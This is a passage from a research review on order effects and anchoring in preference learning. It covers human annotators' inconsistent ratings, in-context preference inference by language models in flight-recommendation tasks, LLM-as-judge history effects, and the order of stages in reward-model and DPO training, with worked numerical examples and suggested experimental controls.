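People clearly adopted the swapped response in only about a fifth of trials. In another third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they hadn't read the new text or still remembered what they had liked. A 91% rate of undetected swaps therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the preferences had changed or never existed. Language models coded the reasons, and some codes were corrected after manual checks and ratings by further models.

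Participants also made each choice before the swap, so ordinary annotation would have recorded their original choice. Wu notes that professional annotation tools often keep both responses on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. The result is stronger evidence against using written explanations to check labels than against the labels themselves, since people can explain a choice they never made.

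Choice blindness could still produce an order effect if a swapped choice influences the choices that follow. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and in which secretly reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. By analogy, an assistant that wrongly told a traveller "you chose the cheapest flight last time" might make them more likely to choose a cheap flight now. Wu didn't measure whether the swaps affected later comparisons of chatbot responses.

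### Unstable ratings in preference datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that chatbot developers should check whether annotators' preferences are stable before deciding how to combine them. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets: PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt from the same chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. But they selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the cases don't show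 how often people contradict themselves. A large change in how someone rates a greeting also may not predict instability on questions where people care about the answer.

PluriHarms compared three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person rated the harm of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Average ratings differed by 15 points for the reactor pair and hardly at all for the other two pairs. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably see a difference between telling someone to ignore alarms and telling them to suppress a shutdown mechanism.

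Removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. It then kept the half of annotators with the lowest inconsistency scores and simulated majority votes among five people.

This measure doesn't require anyone to rate the same item twice. Someone who distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm could score as less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering left a stricter group. That alone would change many close verdicts, whether or not the removed ratings were unreliable. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 changed verdicts when they keep only the more consistent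 half, but also 11 when they keep only the less consistent half.

Defenders of current practice reply that developers could add terms to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator's reliability or strictness. They also argue that random contradictions should cancel out over many ratings and can even help show how strong a preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss many such replies and partly agree, saying that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They worry about answers that contain no preference or that follow the wording or order of presentation, because averaging may not remove those errors.

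Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions also appear among people who pass attention checks, so developers may not be able to remove them by screening out careless annotators. Age, education, politics and other traits also explain almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering by their measure would produce better reward models. Without evidence that filtering helps, the case for checking a few repeated answers is much stronger than the case for discarding half the annotators.

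### How to test for order effects directly

Few experiments vary the order of feedback while people infer someone's preference. Asch varied the order of traits, and Agnew and colleagues varied the order of good and bad advice, but their participants judged a person's character or competence. Tarantola and colleagues studied preferences, but mixed the order of feedback so that it would not affect the comparison. The studies by Wu and by Ghafouri and colleagues examine how stable stated preferences are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "order consistency" check, but their formal version swaps the two responses within a pair, so it tests for an effect of option position instead.

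A direct experiment could show people ten flight choices by one traveller. Three would favour price, three would favour time, and four would be ambiguous because the chosen flight was both cheaper and faster. Half the participants would see the price choices first and the time choices last, and the other half would see the reverse, with the ambiguous choices always in the middle. If a clear choice matches the traveller's true preference two thirds of the time, an exact learner in either group would end 50% sure that the traveller prefers price. A double updater, who counts each ambiguous choice as a clear one for whichever preference already seems more likely, would end 94% sure after seeing the price choices first and 6% sure after seeing the time choices first.

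To help identify the cause of any order effect, researchers could leave out the ambiguous choices for some participants and ask others for a judgement after every choice.

| How people might learn | Clear choices only, judged at the end | Ambiguous choices included, judged at the end | Clear choices only, judged after each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | No order effect | No order effect | No order effect |
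| Double updating | No order effect | Primacy | No order effect |
| Fading attention | Primacy | Primacy | Weaker primacy |
| Running estimate | Recency | Recency | Recency |
| Hogarth and Einhorn's model, for a short and simple series | Primacy | Primacy | Recency |

For stated preferences, researchers could give different people the same comparisons in different random orders. Developers who already repeat a few items to check for consistency could do this with little extra work by also randomizing when each item first appears. If annotators become more lenient towards the same response as the session goes on, its position affects their judgement. If their answers change equally often in both directions, they are unstable, but there is no evidence of a general drift with order. To detect the effect of seeing a particular example early, researchers would also need to compare people who saw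 it at the start with people who saw it at the end.

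## Order effects in language models that read feedback in their context

Language models are easier to test for order effects than people are. An experimenter can show a model ten choices in one order, then show it the same choices in another order in a new conversation, and the first attempt won't affect the second. But few studies of preference inference have reordered the feedback, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied something else.

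### Learning a preference without changing the model

A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, so a flight assistant can use a traveller's earlier choices without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. It relies on attention, a mechanism that sets how much information the model draws from each earlier point in the text at each new point.

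This process can resemble Bayesian inference. *Everything Is Prediction* gives the usual argument. Suppose the training text came from many hidden sources $z$, such as travellers with different tastes. The best prediction of the next item is then

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz.$$

The second factor is a posterior over the sources, so a model that predicts well has to act as if it were inferring which traveller made the choices. If the choices are independent once the traveller is known, their order does not change the posterior.

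But nobody programs this posterior into the model. It is trained to predict ordinary text, where order usually matters, and it also receives each word's position. It has to learn from examples that the order of a list of past bookings doesn't matter, and it may learn this only roughly. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that real language models only partly pass tests of exchangeability, the property that reordering the examples leaves the prediction unchanged.

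A small imbalance in how a model weighs its input can produce an order effect. Suppose a traveller makes two clear choices for price and one for time, each shifting the log-odds by two points. An exact learner that starts at 50% ends up 88% sure that the traveller prefers price. A model that gives the first choice 1.5 times its proper weight, the second 0.9 times and the third 0.6 times ends up 97% sure if the time choice comes last, but only 50% sure if it comes first.

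The model's own replies can also create order effects. If the assistant guesses after the first choice that the traveller wants low fares, that guess becomes part of the input for every later prediction. A model that treats its guess as new information about the traveller counts the first choice twice, much like a double updater that stores its own labels.

### What untrained models do with five choices

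Qiu and colleagues measured how much language models learn in the five-round flight task. After each round, they asked each model to recommend flights from 100 new sets of three and gave no feedback on its answers. These test questions branched off from the main conversation, so they didn't affect later rounds. A random guess is right 33% of the time.

| Who recommends | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
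|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The smaller models' flat results are too low to be explained by anchoring on the first choice. The Bayesian Assistant gets 58% from the first choice alone. A model that learned only from that choice would stay near 58%, but Gemma 2 9B stayed near chance. It apparently learned almost nothing from any of the choices, including the first. Llama 3 70B learned from later rounds and gained more than the people did.

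The smaller models did not do meaningfully better when they were asked to reason step by step, when the flights were described in plain numbers, or when the task was extended to 30 rounds. In an earlier workshop paper, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, the same group (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 2's performance stayed constant as it received more information.

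When the travellers were real people, the untrained models did well after one round but still didn't improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to the models' priors, since many people do prefer cheap flights. An accurate model may therefore seem to be responding to a traveller's feedback when it is only relying on what most travellers want.

### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated traveller. One version of each model learned to give the true answer (the flight the traveller would choose), and the other to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

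| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, than from a teacher that is always right. The right answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't know yet, so a model trained on right answers sees many that the evidence doesn't explain. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the choices so far, so they contain less random variation and are easier to learn from. Graded labels help reward models for much the same reason.

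The training also helped on tasks the models hadn't practised. Gemma's final accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% untrained, 53% after training on true flight answers and 66% after Bayesian training. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. Unlike the untrained model, the Bayesian-trained Gemma also learned more from informative choices, such as a choice between two flights that differ in only one feature, than from less informative ones.

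Neither kind of training encouraged the models to use the order of the rounds. The traveller's preferences stayed fixed, so reordering the earlier rounds would change neither the true answer nor the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation. A model that had learned to give the first choice more weight would have been less accurate as a result.

### Shuffling the first four choices

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether order affected the trained models. They showed the three versions of Gemma 2 9B four rounds of choices and compared each version's fifth-round recommendation with the ideal learner's. Agreement was 84% after Bayesian training, 69% after training on true answers, and close to chance for the untrained model. They then reordered the first four rounds and found no significant difference for either trained model.

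For the model trained on true answers, shuffling multiplied the odds of agreeing with the ideal learner by 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.14). If agreement starts at 69%, that interval corresponds to agreement of about 65% to 72% after shuffling. The estimate for the Bayesian-trained model was almost the same, a drop of about half a percentage point. Bayesian-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also showed no sensitivity to shuffling.

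But this comparison would probably have missed an order effect. Qiu and colleagues generated the flight sets at random, so the rounds were presumably in random order even before they were shuffled. Suppose a model used only the first of the four choices. Shuffling might completely change its recommendation for a particular traveller, but its average agreement would stay the same, because the first choice would be a random one of the four in both sets.

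The high agreement with the ideal learner is better evidence. The ideal learner recommends the same flight in both orders, so a model that matches it in 84% of cases in each order can change its recommendation in at most 32% of cases. It reaches that limit only if it never makes a mistake on the same case in both orders. The corresponding limit for the model trained on true answers is 62%. These limits rule out extreme order effects in the Bayesian-trained model, but not moderate ones. Counting how often the recommendation for the same traveller changes would answer the question directly, and would require only the conversations already in the two test sets.

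Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to estimate each model's belief about the traveller from its internal activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers, and on average they were no further from the ideal learner's after shuffling. That average has the same weakness as the average for recommendations.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested how the Bayesian-trained model combines the choices. It could update a belief after each round and pass it on, or gather all the choices when it has to recommend a flight. They blocked parts of the attention mechanism so that information could flow in only one of these ways. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather the choices at the end, and to 56% when it could only pass beliefs along. The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering, though not exclusively. This matters for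 order effects because double updating requires a running belief that affects how the model interprets the next choice. A model that processes all the choices together has less opportunity to double update.

The task is also a weak test for order effects. The simulated travellers always took the flight with the highest score, so no choice in the main test set contradicted an earlier one. Some choices in the noisy test sets were random, but Tsvilodub and colleagues did not report moving them, having concluded from the shuffling result that their position was irrelevant. An early misleading choice followed by several accurate ones would be a much harder test, as would a clear choice followed by a run of ambiguous ones, the sequence that makes a double updater go wrong.

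### Updating too little and too much

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven open models with an exact learner over much longer sequences. In the simplest task, the model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted each next flip. If $n$ of the first $t$ flips were heads, an exact learner that started with no opinion about the bias would put the chance of heads at

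$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + t}.$$

After 15 heads in 20 flips, the exact answer is 73%. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

A model that weighs every coin flip equally can still stay near 50% or move too far from it, so neither error is an order effect. The first is a failure to update, and the second is overconfidence. The coin data could reveal order effects if someone compared sequences with the same number of heads in different orders, but the published analysis compares the model with the exact learner at each step.

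In another task, closer to preference learning, a model saw 50 movie ratings from a user of one of four types, inferred the type, and predicted the user's rating of another movie. Samanta and colleagues replaced the titles with anonymous labels so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about the movies. Larger models identified the user type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. The movies always appeared in the same order, so if one rating had more influence than another, the cause could be its position or the movie itself.

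*BayesBench* offers evidence that a model's own replies affect how it interprets feedback. In one task, models judged who was at fault in a social conflict as the story unfolded. Models that replied to the person telling the story were persistently biased in that person's favour, compared with models that only read the same material. In a medical task, models assessed urgency less well when they replied to the patient along the way. The evidence was the same in each comparison, so something about taking part in the conversation caused the difference.

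### Verdicts after a run of other verdicts

Many developers use language models as judges and, to save money, have them assess a long series of items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each test item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 other items whose verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

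In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer to an item changed when the item came after other items. The effect was larger for items on which the model's answers varied when the items were presented alone.

The direction of the effect is much less clear. Temkit concludes that models drift towards whichever verdict has dominated, and that a run of "no" shifts them more than a run of "yes". But the paper defines a positive score as a move towards the dominant verdict, and the average score after a run of "no" was −11 percentage points. Taken literally, this means that "no" became less common. The score was +5 points after a run of "yes" and −10 points after a balanced history, where a positive score again means a move towards "no". On this reading, every kind of history made the models more likely to say "yes".

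A follow-up experiment supports the literal reading. Temkit measured the probability that two of the models assigned to "yes" before answering questions about code. When the item appeared alone, the probability was 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose after every kind of history. Perhaps judging other items first makes a model more lenient. At least for these two models, the results don't show that a model imitates its earlier verdicts.

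Two other findings don't depend on the sign of the score. On average, 50 earlier items had no more effect than five, although the effect grew with the length of the history in the follow-up on Llama. Five one-sided verdicts also shifted later answers by about the same amount whether they were at the start of a 50-item history, at the end, or spread throughout it. This is one of the few direct tests of position in a long context, and it found neither primacy nor recency.

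Any effect of the history is an error in this task, because whether a salad is healthy doesn't depend on the previous ten meals. When an assistant infers a traveller's preferences, however, the earlier choices should affect its answer, and the difficulty is telling how much influence is too much.

### Early guesses in long conversations

The best evidence that models hold on to early guesses comes from tasks with stated instructions. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One example asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model given everything except the melting rate might answer three hours. Once given that rate, it should change its answer to five.

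Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received the instruction in pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. Models that received the pieces one at a time did worse even though they often had several attempts, since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

Laban and Hayashi trace much of the problem to models filling gaps in the information with assumptions, proposing a complete solution too early, and then relying on that solution when new details contradict it. This is close to anchoring, with the model's own guess as the anchor. To rule out damage from splitting the instruction into pieces, the researchers also gave the model all the pieces together as a bulleted list.

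However, the experiment compares information given gradually with information given all at once. It doesn't present the same pieces in different orders, and the first piece always states the overall request. A model could also do worse over several turns because it loses track of details, whether they came early or late. And a user who states a requirement leaves less to infer than a traveller who only picks a flight. A similar problem seems likely in preference learning when an assistant has to make a recommendation after the first choice and that recommendation stays in the context. This would need a separate test.

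The table shows how far each study gets towards measuring an order effect.

| Study | What differed between conditions | What the study measured | Primacy or recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Number of choices seen | Failure to update | Not tested |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Order of four choices | Average agreement with the ideal learner | No average change, but changes in single cases not counted |
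| Samanta and colleagues | Amount of evidence, and one prompt or many turns | Updates that were too small or too large | Not tested |
| Temkit | Earlier verdicts and their position | Shift in verdicts on unrelated items | Neither found |
| Laban and Hayashi | Instruction given at once or in pieces | Loss of performance | Reliance on early guesses, but no reordering |

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a recent commercial model responds differently when the rows in a table of one traveller's choices are rearranged. The two commercial models in the flight task, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old. Temkit included newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that history affected them about half as much as it affected GPT-4.1 Nano, but their task was to judge unrelated items. Arcanjo and colleagues gave a language model people's past choices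 and found that its predictions were no better than those of an explicit Bayesian update, but they did not vary the order of the choices.

### Anchoring on numbers

Much of the research on anchoring in language models uses arbitrary numbers, as the classic experiments on people did. The prompt mentions a figure, the model estimates a quantity, and the researcher checks whether the estimate moves towards the figure. Temkit cites Lou and Sun's work as an example and distinguishes this kind of anchoring from the effect of earlier verdicts, where the prompt supplies no reference value.

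Copying is one possible mechanism for numerical anchoring in language models. *Everything Is Prediction* describes induction heads, which are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and reproduce what followed it. They could make a number in the prompt more likely to appear in the answer without changing any belief about the quantity, but their existence doesn't establish that they cause anchoring.

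Such experiments are weak evidence about preference inference. They usually don't require the model to combine several observations, so they can't show whether it gives the first one too much weight. A number in a question can also be a reasonable clue. If someone asks whether a traveller would pay $90 to save an hour, a model may infer that $90 is a plausible amount. A stray number might also shift an assistant's estimate of what an hour is worth to a traveller from $40 to $50 without changing which flights it recommends.

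### Whether anchoring is unavoidable

Some argue that order effects result from how language models are built. Temkit cites Chowdhury's argument that models reading text from left to right attend most to the beginning and end of their input because of their geometry, even before any training. A stronger claim is that anchoring is therefore mathematically unavoidable, whatever the model learns.

That stronger claim can't be true of the architecture in general, because a simple counterexample exists. Suppose the early layers work out, for each round separately, how strongly the traveller's choice supports each candidate preference. When the model has to recommend a flight, it attends equally to all the rounds and averages these results. Multiplying the average by the number of rounds gives the total log-likelihood, which is all that Bayes' rule needs. The model still reads from left to right,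 since no round has to look at a later one, but its answer doesn't depend on their order. (This ignores rounding errors, which may differ slightly between orders.)

An argument about untrained models also can't establish what will remain after training. Training changes how a model distributes its attention, and in the flight task it rewards the model for using every choice. The Bayesian-trained Gemma agreed with an order-invariant learner 84% of the time, which would be impossible if a large order effect were built in. Temkit likewise found that one-sided verdicts had about the same effect at the start of a conversation, at the end or spread throughout it. It notes that a tendency to attend to both ends doesn't explain this.

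These results, including the 84% agreement, are compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on ordinary text tend to have some order effects and that training rarely removes them completely. But that claim is about the size of the effect in a particular model and task, which has to be measured.

### The position of options in prompted models

Order effects are easy to confuse with the effects of an option's position when each round contains a numbered list. Suppose the traveller's first two choices both happen to be Flight 1. If the model then recommends Flight 1 again, it may have inferred a preference from the early choices, be repeating the number, or favour the top of any list. Position can have a large effect. Temkit cites work by Wang and colleagues in which swapping two answers changed win rates by up to 75%.

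One defence of these models is that position effects reflect indifference. A model that rates two flights equally still has to name one, and always naming the first is a harmless way to break the tie. This would explain why the effect is strongest when the options are close in quality. It would also mean that if a verdict reverses when the options are swapped, it should count as a tie rather than as two contradictory preferences.

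But a constant bias would also make order matter less when one option is clearly better. Suppose a model adds one point to the score of whichever flight comes first. If two flights are equally good, it picks a given flight 73% of the time when that flight is first and 27% when it is second, a difference of 46 percentage points. If one flight is four points better, the model picks it 99% of the time when it is first and 95% when it is second, a difference of only 4 percentage points, even though the bias is the same.

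Measuring position effects in log-odds can help distinguish the two explanations. A constant bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the gap between the flights, while a tie-breaking rule has no effect once one flight is clearly better. Researchers can also let the model answer "no preference". A model that only breaks ties should choose that answer often when the options are close, and its remaining verdicts should depend much less on position. Even if position effects reflect indifference, they can cause harm later, because a reward model trained on those verdicts would treat each tie as a real preference.

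To separate the effects of option position and feedback order, an experimenter needs to vary each while holding the other fixed. Rearranging the flights within each round measures the effect of position, and rearranging the rounds measures the effect of order. The traveller's chosen flights should also appear equally often in each position, so that the model can't do well or badly just by repeating a number. Samanta and colleagues use a version of the position control. They ask each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the answers so that each appears once in every position, and average the results.

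The assistant's recommendations complicate reordering whole rounds of a recorded conversation, because they were reactions to the original order. If the experimenter moves them with the rounds, the model may read a confident recommendation before the choices that led to it. If the model writes new recommendations in the new order, any difference could come from the order of the choices or from the new recommendations. Running the test both without recommendations and with new ones would show how much of an order effect comes from the model's own guesses.

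### Shuffling and averaging

A developer can reduce an order effect by showing the model the same choices in several orders, in separate conversations, and averaging its answers. In the earlier example with unequal weights, the model's belief in the price preference is 50%, 92% or 97%, depending on whether the time choice comes first, second or third. The average of these probabilities is 80%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly the right answer, 88%, because each choice receives each of the three weights once across the three orders.

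A developer can put each of five choices in every position once by using five rotations of the list rather than all 120 possible orders. This takes five runs instead of one. If the answers hardly vary, the developer also learns that order has little effect and can stop doing the extra runs.

Averaging removes only errors that depend on order. It would not have helped the untrained Gemma, which was close to chance. It also doesn't correct a model that treats each ambiguous choice as support for its current estimate and so ends up overconfident in every order. If a traveller's preferences have changed, shuffling removes the information that would show the change.

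### Restating the evidence

Another remedy is to repeat all the feedback to the model in one message. Laban and Hayashi define two versions. In Recap, the user repeats every piece of the instruction at the end of the conversation, and the model gets one more attempt. In Snowball, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn and adds a new one.

Both versions make the information easier to find, but leave the model's earlier answers in the conversation. If the model is anchoring on those answers, a fresh conversation that contains only the evidence should work better. A flight assistant, for example, could store the traveller's choices outside the chat and insert them as a list before each recommendation, without its previous guesses.

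Samanta and colleagues showed models the same coin flips either one at a time or in a single prompt. The format visibly affected smaller models and had less effect on larger ones. But models of all sizes still updated too little or too much when they saw all the flips at once. Restating the evidence as a single list still puts it in some order, so whether that order matters also needs to be checked.

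Temkit recommends judging each unrelated item in a fresh conversation, so that earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. The fallback, mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", has less support because balanced histories shifted the answers almost as much as histories full of "no".

### Keeping an explicit belief

A developer can also separate a model's estimate of the traveller's preferences from its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues prompted models to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then had a program pick the flight that best fitted those ratings.

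| Model | Accuracy when the model picks the flight | Accuracy when a program uses the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian training | 76% | 72% |

The ratings helped most of the untrained models, which suggests that these models had learned more about the traveller than their recommendations showed. Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar when they read beliefs from the models' internal activity and let the ideal learner's rule choose the flight. Agreement with the ideal learner rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true answers. The Bayesian-trained model gained less, from 84% to 86%, because it already made good use of what it had inferred.

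Even when a model is asked to state its beliefs, they can still depend on the order of the feedback. The model forms its ratings by reading the whole conversation, and if an early choice influences them too much, the program will act on the error. Showing the model its saved ratings in the next round would also risk counting the same choices twice.

A more reliable method is to have the language model describe each choice separately, without seeing the current belief or the other choices. It might record which flights were on offer, which one the traveller took and what the traveller said about it. A program then calculates the likelihood of each choice under every candidate preference and multiplies the likelihoods. The order of the choices doesn't affect the result, even if the model would be inconsistent in a long conversation. The drawback is that someone has to list the candidate preferences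 in advance, which is simple for four features of a flight but, as Qiu and colleagues note about their shopping task, difficult when people can want almost anything from a product.

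## Order effects in reward models and policies trained on feedback

A program that multiplies likelihoods gives the same answer whatever order the examples come in, but a model that learns by gradient steps may not, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. This applies to both reward models and policies, the chatbots or other agents that developers train to behave as people prefer.

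### Shuffled and staged training

The traveller in the earlier example chose flight A over flight B 70 times out of 100. A simple reward model learns only the gap between the two flights' scores, starting from zero. Each choice moves the gap towards the chosen flight by 0.1 times the probability that the model gave to the other flight. The table shows what the model predicts after one pass through the choices.

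| Order of the choices | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|
| All 70 choices of A, then all 30 of B | 46% |
| All 30 choices of B, then all 70 of A | 83% |
| Shuffled | About 68% on average |

Training on all the choices of A before the choices of B produces a recency effect, leaving the model's predicted probability of A below the correct 70%. After 70 choices of A, the model assigns A a high probability, so the first choice of B moves the reward gap about six times as far as the last choice of A did. Shuffling mixes the two kinds of choice throughout training, which leaves only a small order effect that varies randomly from run to run. Developers also average the gradient over a batch of comparisons before each step, so order within a batch has no effect.

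If the developer kept training on the shuffled choices with smaller and smaller steps, the prediction would approach 70% from any starting point, because this loss has only one minimum. A neural network's loss can have many minima, so the network's starting point may matter however long training lasts.

*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model, says that reward models memorize so much that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data. The model's developers therefore trained their reward model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. A recency effect would favour the better labels, but the maximum learning rate was about 13 times lower in the second stage, which limits how far those labels could move the model.

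### The same sources in different sequences

Several studies of staged training use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the chatbot itself, scoring each response by how much more probable it is under the chatbot than under a frozen reference model (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*).

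In theory, the order of the stages need not matter. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, analyse training on one source of comparisons after another, where each stage uses the model from the previous stage as its reference. They prove that if every stage reaches its exact optimum on unlimited data, the final model is

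$$\pi_S(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x, y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $S$ is the set of sources and $f_i$ is what source $i$ contributes to the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sum is the same in any order, just as the product of likelihoods is in Bayes' rule.

A result that doesn't depend on order can still be wrong. Suppose two sources contain the same pair of responses, and 70% of people in each source prefer the first. Training on the pooled data would produce a score gap that predicts 70%. Training on one source and then the other, in either order, would add the two gaps and predict 84%, as if agreement between the sources made the preference stronger. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that staged and pooled training can differ even at the exact optimum.

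Real training stops short of the optimum, so they also tested whether order mattered in practice. They divided UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons, into nine sources by the origin of the prompts. They trained four language models on three, six or all nine sources, using three orders for each number of sources, one of which was the reverse of another. For each of 512 held-out comparisons, they measured how strongly each trained model favoured the preferred response. They averaged the absolute differences between models trained in different orders and compared this with the average difference between runs that used the same order but different random seeds.

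The differences between sequences were never more than twice those between repeated runs. Most of these tests used a relative of DPO with a squared loss, but DPO gave similar results on the two smallest models. This is a better test of order than comparing average accuracy before and after shuffling, because it measures differences between models on each held-out comparison separately and so would detect opposite changes that cancel in an average.

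But the models were small, from 135 million to just under 4 billion parameters, and the sources were unlikely to conflict because, although they covered different prompts, their labels all came from the same dataset's quality scores. A twofold difference would also be a real, if small, order effect. For the smallest model, Tamine and colleagues compared staged with pooled training. The two methods produced different preferences in 1.3% of held-out comparisons with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

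### When a later objective displaces an earlier one

Order could matter more when successive stages teach different things. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives in turn, such as being helpful and then being harmless. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons in which the trained model favoured the preferred response more than the original model did. An unchanged model would score 50%.

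| Objective | Trained first, before the other objective | Trained first, at the end | Trained last, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
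| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Later training partly overwrote five of the eight objectives, which lost 6 to 11 points but did not fall back to 50%. The other three held steady or improved.

Whether an earlier preference survived depended on how strong its training signal was and how compatible the two objectives were. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness comparisons contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. Training on them produced an average score gap of 14.1, against 0.9 for harmlessness in HH-RLHF, and later training on helpfulness didn't weaken it. Instruction following and honesty supported each other. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty figure to 84.3% before the model had seen any honesty comparisons.

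The order effect is the difference between the last two columns, which compare models trained on the same data in opposite orders. The drop after the second stage doesn't isolate this effect, because the two objectives compete in either order. Helpfulness in HH-RLHF, for example, reached 66.1% when it was the only objective trained so far, but finished at 57.8% even when it came last. Six of the eight objectives did better when they came last, and the average advantage was 1.3 points. The two exceptions were both harmlessness. This suggests a weak recency effect, with no general sign of anchoring on the first objective. Even the recency effect is uncertain, because the study lists only one random seed and some differences are smaller than the sampling error of a test set with at most 1,000 comparisons.

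Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage directly reversed the first. They compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses and suggest indirect drift instead. They treat this as suggestive because they measured gradients only for the small set of added weights they trained and used a fixed batch of earlier comparisons. Noise in small batches would also pull the measured cosines towards zero.

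### Early data that makes later learning harder

Evidence that early data has a lasting effect comes from outside preference learning. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) defines primacy bias as the extent to which early data impairs a model's ability to learn from later data.

Small image classifiers were first trained on pictures with random labels, then mostly on pictures with correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than identical networks that had started with correct labels, while the widest networks were hardly affected. By the end, networks of all sizes did poorly on the random labels, so the early data had impaired the narrow networks' later learning even though they had largely forgotten it. Narrow networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the early data, which may be why they adapted less well.

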